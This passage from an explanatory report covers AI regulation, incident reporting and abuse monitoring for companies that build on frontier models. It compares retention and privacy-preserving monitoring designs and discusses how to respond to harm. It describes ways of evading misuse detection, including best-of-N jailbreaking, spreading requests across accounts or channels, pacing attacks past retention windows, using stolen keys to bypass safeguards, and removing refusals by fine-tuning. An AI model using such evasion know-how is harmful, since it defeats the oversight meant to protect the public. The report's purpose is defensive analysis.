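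In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had assisted the wrongdoing by providing computing services while knowing of the danger.

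At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and those brought by other families, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Google's alleged connection to the app was also much closer than a cloud seller's connection to one of its thousands of customers. The ruling suggests that suppliers could be held liable if they help build a product and know about its dangers, but it doesn't show that supplying a model or renting out servers is enough to make them liable.

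### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Offering a model to outside companies through an API counts as a release.

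New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026 to resemble California's law more closely. Like that law, it requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois legislators also took up rules for frontier developers, and a company should check the final text and start date before relying on any summary.

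The California and New York laws deal with disasters such as attacks with biological weapons. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An integrator can use the reports that developers publish, but neither law requires it to test a homework app or check a pharmacy's leaflets. California's law may also cover companies that fine-tune a frontier model, because it counts the computing power used in the original training as well as in later changes.

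Other state laws apply directly to the company offering the product. California's SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI since August 2025, except where a licensed professional provides the treatment and uses AI only for supporting tasks. An integrator should therefore look for laws about its type of product as well as laws about AI models.

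In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### Incidents that companies must report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, severe disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. For example, if the bank's loan system unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin, that could be a serious incident even though nobody was injured.

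| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The system's provider; a separate deployer must tell the provider immediately | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for severe disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Without undue delay |
| California | The frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
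| New York, from 2027 | The large frontier developer | 72 hours |

For high-risk systems, these duties will matter in practice only once the high-risk rules apply. Reports normally go to a national authority. In July, the European Union changed the rules so that providers of systems supervised by the AI Office will report to that office instead.

Many ordinary failures fall outside all four rules. If the pharmacy's assistant recommends a dangerous dose to one woman, the harm falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophe. In the EU, the pharmacy would have to report the injury under the medical-device rules if the assistant is a medical device. If it isn't, the AI Act probably doesn't require the pharmacy to tell the authorities or the developer. A developer that wants to hear about such cases has to require reports in its contracts.

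### The debate over regulating downstream developers

The gaps in these laws have led to a debate about whether companies that modify a model should have safety duties of their own. Williams and colleagues call these companies downstream developers. The term covers, for example, a bank that fine-tunes a model or adds software that makes it more capable, but not a company that uses a model unchanged.

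The main argument for regulating companies that modify models is that they can undo what the law requires of the original developer. If a company removes a model's refusals, a regulator with power only over the original developer can't order that company to stop. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbids the parent to do. Under direct rules, well-meaning companies would know what to check, and a simple duty to register would let regulators see who is modifying powerful models.

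One argument against placing legal duties on companies that modify models is that there are too many for a regulator to examine. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Compliance costs would also burden start-ups most. Many companies that modify models have too little access to the model to know when they have damaged its safeguards. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm, though they point out that causation is hard to prove.

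Legislators could instead make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. The developer could check who its customers are, restrict fine-tuning and allow for later improvements to a model when judging whether it is safe. But a developer that is answerable for everything its customers do may ban useful changes or store far more of their conversations. It also has little control over a model once anyone can download it. Leaving the matter to liability law would avoid these problems, but courts act only after someone has been hurt, and the injured person may struggle to prove which company was at fault.

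Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties for the original developer, then adding narrow rules for downstream developers if harms continue. These rules would apply to a company only if it modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to believe its change could create an unacceptable risk. The company would then have to register and show that the modified model was still safe enough.

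This is a better test than computing power alone because it concerns what the modification did to the model. It also keeps duties on the original developer, who may do less under a rule that binds only the integrator. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", because a bank that weakens a model's refusals by accident might never find out, and would then have no duty to act. Developers that offer fine-tuning could close much of this gap by running the same safety questions before and after each job and sending the customer both results, so that the bank would know if its model's refusals had collapsed.

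## Detecting misuse when the developer cannot read the conversations

Once a product is open to the public, some people will misuse it in ways that no test or contract anticipated. A developer usually detects this misuse by examining the requests its model receives. But if another company runs the model, or if nobody keeps the conversations, the developer may have little to examine. In 2026 this problem led to a dispute between Anthropic and many of its business customers, who wanted its most capable models but didn't want Anthropic to store their text.

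### How abuse monitoring works

Abuse monitoring combines automated and human checks. A typical system works like this:

1. A classifier scores each request and answer, and the system blocks the worst ones immediately.
2. The system stores the text for a limited time, along with the score and the account that sent it.
3. Slower software compares the stored requests and looks for patterns, such as one account sending hundreds of versions of the same forbidden question.
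4. The software flags suspicious activity and ranks it by severity.
5. A reviewer reads the flagged text, along with what came before and after it, and decides whether it is misuse.
6. The company warns, restricts or suspends the account, or does nothing.

If the company doesn't store the text, it can still block individual requests, but it can't compare them later or give a reviewer anything to read.

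By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days. The logs may contain requests, answers and classifier results. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

The table shows who holds the text in several channels, before any special arrangement for privacy.

| Channel | Who holds the stored text | Who may read flagged text |
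|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or the Claude app | The developer | The developer's staff |
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft's staff, not OpenAI's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API | Anthropic | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Claude Fable 5.1 through Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Depends on Amazon's terms |
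| Partner's branded product | Whichever company the contract names | Whichever company the contract names |
| ChatGPT through Siri, without an account | Nobody, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it | Normally nobody |

This division makes misuse harder to detect when someone spreads it across several channels. Someone could send half of a suspicious series of requests through OpenAI's API and the other half through Azure. OpenAI's reviewers would see one half and Microsoft's the other, and each half alone might not look serious enough to act on.

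### Zero data retention and its exceptions

OpenAI gives approved API customers two ways to keep their text out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Under modified abuse monitoring, customers can still use features that store text for other purposes, such as continuing a conversation later. Zero data retention also stops OpenAI's main text interfaces from storing answers, even if the customer's software is set to store them.

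Zero data retention still leaves several ways for text to remain on a server:

- Some features don't support it. Uploaded files, saved conversations and fine-tuning data can remain until the customer deletes them.
- OpenAI's servers may keep an encrypted numerical form of a prompt for up to 24 hours, so that they don't have to process the same text again.
- OpenAI checks uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. It keeps images that its classifier flags and has a person review them.
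- If the model sends text to another company's software, that company's own rules apply.

The pharmacy could easily overlook the first of these. If it fine-tunes a model on old customer conversations, OpenAI keeps the file of those conversations until the pharmacy deletes it, even though OpenAI keeps no copy of new ones.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a customer for a particular model, after notifying the customer in writing. In one version, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep requests that its classifiers flag and let its staff read them. It reserves this for cases where it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. A pharmacy that promises its customers that nobody will ever store their questions is therefore promising more than OpenAI has promised the pharmacy.

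### What the customer takes on

Customers who choose either arrangement become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. OpenAI still checks each request automatically, but it can't investigate a pattern in text it hasn't kept.

The pharmacy therefore has to do some of the work the developer used to do. It needs to link requests from the same user, limit how many each person can send, and have someone read the worrying ones. It could keep flagged conversations for 30 days under a random user number and allow only two trained pharmacists to open them. If the pharmacy keeps no conversations either, a customer who complains about a dangerous answer may have the only copy.

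Many small integrators will not have anyone to handle misuse alerts. Before approving zero data retention, a developer should ask the integrator who will read the alerts, including at weekends, and what that person can do about them. A bank with a round-the-clock security team can answer easily, but a three-person company that sells a companion chatbot probably can't, even though its users may need the monitoring more.

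### Why a flagged request proves little

The earlier example of misuse without account history used a filter that missed half of the harmful requests, but a much better detector also produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The detector catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that a flagged request is harmful is:

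99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%

Catching the last harmful request would hardly change this figure. The company would need to reduce false alarms instead. For half of all alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

Reading all of these alarms at five minutes each would take about 840 hours a day, or the work of 105 people. The company could add a slower automated check that reads the whole conversation around each flagged request. If this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, 89 true alarms and 500 false ones remain. Six or seven reviewers could read those in a day. The second check misses ten harmful requests that the first one caught, but the reviewers can give proper attention to the rest.

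The rest of a conversation helps a reviewer interpret a message, because very different people can use the same words. A nurse, a crime novelist and someone at risk of suicide might all ask how many tablets would kill an adult. Earlier in the conversation, the nurse may have mentioned a patient, or the person at risk may have said goodbye to someone. A reviewer who receives only the question and a score has to guess which kind of person is asking.

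### How weak signs add up

Comparing requests over time can turn several weak signs into strong evidence. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to somebody planning a cyberattack. A certain kind of request, such as a question about how a particular login system works, is five times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. If the requests are independent of each other, the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are:

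odds after *n* such requests = (1 ÷ 100,000) × 5ⁿ

After one request, the odds of an attack are only 1 in 20,000, so no sensible company would act. After eight requests, the odds are about 4 to 1 in favour, a probability of roughly 80%.

How long records are stored therefore matters. If the attacker sends one of these requests a week, an analysis that covers 30 days can never include more than five of them, and the odds reach only about 3%. Spreading the requests over several accounts has a similar effect.

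However, the requests are not really independent. A company's own security tester may have a legitimate reason to ask all eight questions in one morning, so the formula overstates the evidence of misuse. The reviewer needs to know what the account is for, which the customer usually knows better than the developer.

Developers give similar examples from practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. It also mentions spying by states and large extortion campaigns, which may become visible only across many requests.

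### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule took effect on June 9, 2026, the day the company designated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as "covered models". Anthropic uses this term for models that are much more capable than earlier ones and could do more harm if misused. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology, so Anthropic could offer it more widely.

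Anthropic required that every request to these models and every answer be stored for 30 days. This applied wherever customers bought the models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the stored text stayed with the cloud provider. The rule mainly affected businesses that had been using Claude with zero data retention. It changed nothing for people using the Claude app, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

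Under the rule, Anthropic's staff could not read the text by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation in certain cases, such as when the automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless the system had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report quoted in Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. The company also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that customers remained unhappy even after Anthropic said it would not apply the rule to its latest Opus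 model.

### Why customers objected

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that customers generally understood the value of storing data to detect misuse but found it difficult to use models that required it. A bank that lets another company store its text has to tell its clients, change contracts and check that company's security. Rules may also prevent even a careful reviewer at Anthropic from reading certain material, such as a lawyer's confidential advice or reports of a medicine's side effects.

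CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further and says that storing such data would break the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. That is too sweeping, because the GDPR lets companies keep personal data for a limited time for a specific purpose and with a legal basis. But a hospital may have promised its patients more privacy than the law requires, and it can't break that promise just to get a better model.

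Customers could also question the choice of 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that 30 days was the right period. The earlier arithmetic suggests there may be no single right period, because a patient attacker can slow down to suit any limit.

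### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative on August 19. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that checks on single requests miss some serious risks, but says OpenAI's staff don't need access to the text to detect them. Its system, Private Safety Processing, works in these steps:

1. The customer stores its requests and answers on infrastructure that it controls.
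2. OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together and look for signs of misuse.
3. If they find a problem, the customer receives a full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. The customer investigates using its own records.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act. If the customer disagrees, it can choose to send OpenAI some of the text as part of an appeal.

"Zero data retention" here means that OpenAI keeps none of the text. The customer keeps it so that the system has something to compare. The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something. He described the difference between the companies in August as one of evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the developer to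 keep the alert.

A signal this small can protect the text well. If there were 20 categories and four levels of severity, OpenAI could receive only 80 different signals, far too few to reveal a conversation. If the design allows it, a customer could check that nothing else is sent by inspecting everything that leaves its systems.

OpenAI also said it was developing a version in which it stores the text but the customer controls the encryption keys. Its current documentation describes a similar arrangement, Private Retention, in which OpenAI stores encrypted text and staff don't review it unless the law requires them to. OpenAI can move a customer to this arrangement for particular models after written notice. The documentation's description doesn't specify who holds the keys, so a customer should ask. If OpenAI holds them, the customer is relying on OpenAI's promise not to review the text.

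### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced a similar system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that somebody has stolen a customer's login details. The customer's staff review the alerts.

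Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. A company might turn on the first and forget the others, so its clients can't tell who can read their text just from knowing that it uses EFS. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storing and moving the data.

EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this to their own internal business applications, though some products built on Claude can also offer it to eligible business customers. Anthropic's rules and immediate checks on requests still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement if it finds misuse.

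This interim arrangement weakens the claim that 30 days of storage was essential for safety, because for nearly three months Anthropic let some customers use the models without the monitoring it had described as necessary. Limiting those customers to internal use reduces the risk, since a bank knows more about its employees than a public app's developer knows about its users. But it does little about stolen login details, which Anthropic had given as a main reason for storing data. Anthropic most likely considered the extra risk real but small enough to accept for a while to keep important customers.

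The table compares the designs.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic, or with the cloud seller on Bedrock and Google Cloud | In the customer's cloud account | On infrastructure the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer controls the storage |
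| What the developer receives | Flagged text, through restricted access | An alert without the text | The alert's category and severity |
| Who reviews alerts | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides whether to act using only the signal |

The two newer designs are now very similar. In both, the customer holds the text and the developer's software looks for misuse. Both also depend on the customer having people who can investigate an alert.

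### The state of both systems in late 2026

OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In November, OpenAI's documentation listed it as an option for API customers, who must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and the documentation now refers customers to one.

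Anthropic started releasing an early version of EFS on November 23. Metz reports that customers must still keep the text for 30 days but can now store it on their own cloud service. The headline's phrase "zero data retention option" could therefore mislead a customer whose policy is to delete everything immediately.

Metz also gives new details from Jon Turow, who leads the safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional "15-minute scans" of the stored text. It isn't clear whether each scan lasts 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of activity. If it covers only 15 minutes of activity, it would miss an attack spread over several weeks.

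Turow said Anthropic also receives an alert, without access to the text. The September announcement mentioned only alerts to the customer, and Help Net Security took it to mean that nobody at Anthropic would read the alerts. Customers should ask what Anthropic's alert contains, since even a category and a company's name can be sensitive. A leaked alert about possible biological weapons work at a named drug company would be damaging, especially if the work turned out to be vaccine research.

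The 30-day rule still applies to Anthropic's newest covered models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined the list on November 9. Neither company's system changes much for ordinary consumers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still covers people without enterprise subscriptions, and The Next Web says Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

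OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would hide text from the company while the model is processing it. Private Safety Processing protects text in storage, but the model's server still has to read each request to answer it. Private Inference would run the model inside a protected part of the hardware, much as Apple does for Siri's cloud requests. ifeng's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened an early test to a small group of customers on November 25 and hadn't announced a price.

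OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published a week earlier, that it monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external settings. Some external settings therefore lack this monitoring, and a company judging a particular channel should ask whether that channel is one of them.

### What the developer gives up

Letting customers hold the text makes some investigations harder. Suppose a thief steals login details from eight companies and uses each company's account to send one of the eight requests from the earlier example. If the software examines each company's storage separately, it finds only one request in each, which looks harmless on its own. A developer that held all the text could compare the requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how it would do this when the accounts belong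 to separate customers.

The customer may also be the one misusing the model. Both systems send the full alert to the company whose account triggered it, and a dishonest company could ignore the alert or invent an innocent explanation. The developer's own signal is an important protection because the developer can still suspend the account, but it would have to decide without seeing the evidence. The company might also delete the stored text. A developer should therefore require proof that the records are complete, and stop serving its most capable models to an account whose records disappear.

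Monitoring can also raise false alarms. If OpenAI receives a severe alert about a hospital, it may have to choose between cutting off a useful medical tool and leaving a possible attacker connected. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details about how it would handle such mistakes. The hospital can appeal by sharing the conversations, but the privacy rules that led it to choose the system may prevent that. The hospital should decide before launch what it could share, such as a version with patients' names removed.

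Developers may also find it harder to improve their detectors. Engineers usually learn from examples that a detector missed or wrongly flagged, but here the customers have those examples. Customers could share some, but those who do may not be typical.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on this kind of privacy technology, acknowledges several unsolved problems. The summary of his conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among them. Updates are difficult because customers may want to inspect the monitoring software before it reads their text, but the developer will want to change it the same day if somebody discovers a new kind of attack.

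### Weighing privacy against safety

The case for letting the customer keep the conversations, rather than the developer, is strongest when the customer is a large company whose own employees use the model. The company knows who they are, already monitors its computers and can question an employee about an alert. It may also understand the text better than the developer could. For example, a drug company's safety officer can quickly tell whether a question about a virus belongs to an approved project. If the developer has no copy of the text, criminals also have one fewer place to steal it from.

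The case is much weaker for a public app with anonymous users and a small staff. If the pharmacy's assistant serves a million people, the pharmacy can't ask each of them what they meant. It also has a commercial reason to interpret alerts generously, because suspending users loses customers. For such a channel, the developer should itself keep the text for a limited time, or require the integrator to hire an outside reviewer.

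The model's capability also matters, and Anthropic leaves its less capable models under their existing terms. That seems right, since storing everyone's text is certain to reduce privacy but helps only if there is serious misuse to catch.

Refusing customer-held storage altogether would also harm safety in one way, because some customers would go elsewhere. A system that banks and hospitals will accept could prevent more harm than a stricter one they avoid, even if it catches somewhat less misuse. The most important number in the dispute is therefore how much less it catches, and neither company gave that figure when announcing its system.

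### Testing a system that nobody outside can see

The public evidence for both systems comes almost entirely from the companies that sell them. Neither announcement cites an independent test of how much misuse the system catches, how often it raises false alarms or whether the text stays hidden. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on EFS, including banks that examined the design closely. Help Net Security rightly calls this feedback from a self-selected group of large buyers. Those buyers mainly wanted to know who could read their data, so their approval is stronger evidence about privacy than about detection.

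Gogia thinks the basic design can work because security teams have long relied on signals derived from data instead of the data itself. He considers verification the hard part.

An outside tester could measure detection without reading any customer's text. With the developer's permission, the tester could open ordinary-looking accounts and run 50 scripted series of requests, each imitating a real kind of misuse. Some should last an hour and others several weeks, and some should be spread across several accounts. If the system detected 40 of the 50, the tester could say with 95% confidence that it catches between about 66% and 90% of similar cases. Real attackers would adapt to the system, so the true detection rate could be lower. The tester should report results for slow attacks and attacks spread across accounts separately from the rest, because those are the cases that justify storing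 text.

Customers can help measure false alarms by reporting how many alerts they received each month and how many their staff confirmed as misuse, without describing any of them. If 40 companies together received 2,000 alerts and confirmed 30, the developer would know that only 1.5% were confirmed and that it shouldn't suspend accounts automatically. The developer should check some of these figures independently, because a company may prefer to record its own employee's misuse as a false alarm.

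## Responding when harm occurs in a partner's product

Even good monitoring misses some harms, which are discovered only when someone complains. Suppose a father asks the pharmacy's assistant how much of a medicine to give his six-year-old, and it gives him the adult dose. The child is ill overnight, a doctor spots the mistake, and the father writes to the pharmacy's help desk. If the pharmacy's search found the wrong leaflet, the pharmacy can fix the problem itself. If the model misread the right leaflet, the pharmacy needs help from the developer, which doesn't yet know about the complaint.

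### How a report travels

The user, or someone close to them, often notices this kind of harm first, because a misuse filter won't flag a wrong dose. The integrator's support staff usually hear about it next. Sometimes outsiders find the problem, as PIRG did with FoloToy's bear, or the developer's monitoring detects something the integrator hasn't noticed. The developer and integrator therefore need a way to report problems to each other.

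The father's message can stall at several points. A support agent may apologise for the wrong information and close the case. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney seems to have got no further than a support forum. The pharmacy's programmers may type in the same question, get a correct answer and decide that the father misread the screen. If the model gives the wrong dose only one time in 50, they will probably miss the fault in five tries and would need about 150 to be 95% sure of seeing it. The cloud seller's help desk may then check that the service was running normally that night and close the case again.

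Meanwhile, the records may be deleted. Suppose the company that runs the model deletes requests after 30 days. A customer complains 12 days after a bad answer, the pharmacy investigates for 10 days, and the cloud seller's help desk takes another 9 to find the right team. It is now day 31, and the record is gone. The pharmacy should ask the other companies to preserve the record on the day the complaint arrives, before anyone knows who was at fault.

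| Information | Who usually has it | What the others need it for |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation and its time | Integrator | To see what the user asked and what the assistant answered |
| System prompt, retrieved documents and app version | Integrator | To tell a wrong leaflet from a model that misread the right one |
| Exact model version and the request's reference number | The company that runs the model | To repeat the request under the same conditions |
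| Filter settings and decisions | The company that runs the filter | To learn whether the filter missed the answer or was switched off |
| Similar reports from other products | Developer | To judge whether the fault is in the model |
| Other users who received the same answer | Integrator | To warn them, which the developer usually can't do |

Other affected users are easy to forget once the original complaint has been explained. The pharmacy can search its stored conversations for other parents whose questions brought up an adult leaflet. If it stores no conversations, it may have to warn everyone who has used the assistant since the fault began.

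### Remedies from narrow to broad

| Remedy | Who can apply it | When it fits | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one end user | Integrator; the developer if it can tell users apart | One person is misusing the product | Nobody, if the block is correct |
| Change a filter | Whoever runs the filter | The bad requests or answers are easy to recognise | People with harmless questions that look similar |
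| Require a fix by a set date | Developer or cloud seller requires it; integrator does the work | The fault is in the instructions, documents or screens | Anyone harmed before the fix is ready |
| Suspend a feature | Integrator; the developer for abilities it supplies, such as reading images | One part of the product is causing serious harm | Everyone who uses that feature |
| Suspend the integrator | Developer or cloud seller, whichever holds the account | The integrator is the abuser, or won't or can't stop the harm | Every user of the product |

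The companies should choose the narrowest remedy that will stop the harm in time. Suppose three parents a day ask about a child and are told the adult dose, and the pharmacy needs five days to repair its search. If it does nothing else, 15 more children may be at risk. A filter for questions about children would take a few hours to set up, but an untested one could miss a parent who writes "my little one weighs 20 kilos".

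So the pharmacy should switch off all answers about doses within the hour. This might inconvenience 2,000 people a day, who can ask a pharmacist instead. The pharmacy can restore answers for adults once the filter has passed its tests, and the rest once the search works. For a minor fault, such as a wrong opening time, the developer can just ask for a correction by Friday.

Suspending an integrator is the right response if the company itself is the abuser or ignores the deadline for a fix. It is a poor response to one bad user, but a developer that can't tell the integrator's users apart may have few other options. If the pharmacy gets the model through a cloud seller, the developer may have no account to suspend and has to ask the seller to act.

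### How an identifier singles out one person

OpenAI asks integrators to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that these codes help the company find the source of high-risk requests and block individual users instead of the integrator's whole organisation. Integrators can also route warnings about a code, or notices that OpenAI has deactivated it, to their own support or investigation staff.

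The code doesn't have to reveal who the person is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells integrators to hash the username or email address, which means running it through a formula that always turns the same input into the same string. For visitors who haven't logged in, the integrator can send a code for the current session. If OpenAI blocks a code, the integrator can look up the account behind it.

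A simple hash gives only partial privacy, since anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. The pharmacy can prevent this by mixing a secret value into the hash. Its codes would then differ from every other company's, so OpenAI couldn't use them to recognise the same person in two apps. This protects honest users, but it also makes someone who spreads misuse over several products harder to detect.

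OpenAI recommends the identifier but doesn't require it. Its instructions for image requests conflict. The safety-checks page lists the identifier as available for image requests, while OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* tells integrators to send the same code in a field called "user". According to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*, the identifier has replaced that field. An integrator that offers images should confirm which field works before relying on it.

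Any company between the integrator and the developer has to pass the code along. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* gives a programming example for doing this through Vercel's gateway, which forwards requests to OpenAI's models.

### An app with 400,000 users and one abuser

Suppose a study app has 400,000 users, and one of them sends 200 requests a day for help with software that steals passwords. The developer's classifier flags 60 of the 200.

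Without identifiers, the developer sees 60 flagged requests from one business customer but can't tell whether one person or 60 people sent them. It can refuse the flagged requests, but the abuser still gets answers to some of the other 140. It can send the times of the requests to the app's owner and ask who made them, but even if the owner keeps good records and replies in two days, the abuser sends another 400 requests in the meantime. Or it can suspend the app, which stops the abuser immediately but also cuts off 399,999 other people, a loss of about 800,000 person-days of use over two days.

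With identifiers, all 60 flagged requests carry the same code. The developer blocks that code within minutes, without disrupting other users, and notifies the owner, who closes the account.

The identifier also lets the developer act on weaker evidence. If the developer is 90% sure that a user is misusing the app, blocking that user's identifier has a 10% chance of wrongly excluding one person, who can appeal. Suspending the whole app would certainly exclude 399,999 innocent people, so the developer would sensibly wait for stronger proof while the misuse continued.

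The block may not last. If the abuser can open a new account in 10 minutes and the developer takes an hour to notice the new code, the abuser is locked out for only 10 minutes in every 70. The app's owner has to make new accounts harder to get, for example by asking for a phone number or payment card. Blocking a session code is even less effective, because the abuser may get a new one just by reopening the page.

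The developer also depends on the integrator to send accurate codes. A careless integrator might use the same code for everybody, and a dishonest one might invent a new code for every request. The developer can catch the most obvious cases by comparing the number of codes with the number of users the integrator claims to have.

### When the account holder is the victim

Sometimes the abuser is an outsider rather than one of the integrator's users. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of unnamed people in a US federal court over misuse of its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft alleged that they had stolen customers' API keys, the secret strings that let software use an account. It said they used the keys to get into the service, bypassed its safeguards and sold the access to others, who made harmful images. Microsoft cut off the access it had identified and later named some of the people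 it accused.

The misuse would have appeared in the service's records under the names of paying customers whose keys had been stolen. Suspending them would have punished the victims of the theft. The better first step is to cancel the stolen key and give the customer a new one, which stops the thief and lets the customer's product work again as soon as its programmers install the new key.

An end-user identifier is less useful here, because a thief with the key can bypass the pharmacy's app and send requests with a made-up identifier or none at all. But if the app has always sent identifiers, a sudden run of requests without them is a good reason to call the pharmacy and ask whether someone has stolen its key.

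### OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor

The broadest remedy does much more damage when the integrator is large. Cursor is a popular coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had already absorbed the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*).

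Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's contract. It wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service, and gave two examples from Musk's other companies. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms by using OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of any breach and praised its team.

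OpenAI proposed shutting off Cursor's access on November 12, 76 days away, which it said was the longest notice the contract allowed. Cursor could keep the models it already had until then but would get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra. The contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owners. If OpenAI had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it could have lost that right, so a clause like this encourages a developer to act on suspicion.

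No published figure shows how many people the cutoff would have affected. Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder and by then a SpaceX executive, wrote that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). That could mean one user in 20 relied on them entirely, or half of all users relied on them for a tenth of their work.

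Programmers would have had other ways to reach the models. OpenAI suggested connecting a personal API key or installing its own coding assistant, Codex, inside Cursor. But a personal key wouldn't have worked with autocomplete, background agents or several other features (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*, 2026). Usage would also have been billed separately from any ChatGPT subscription.

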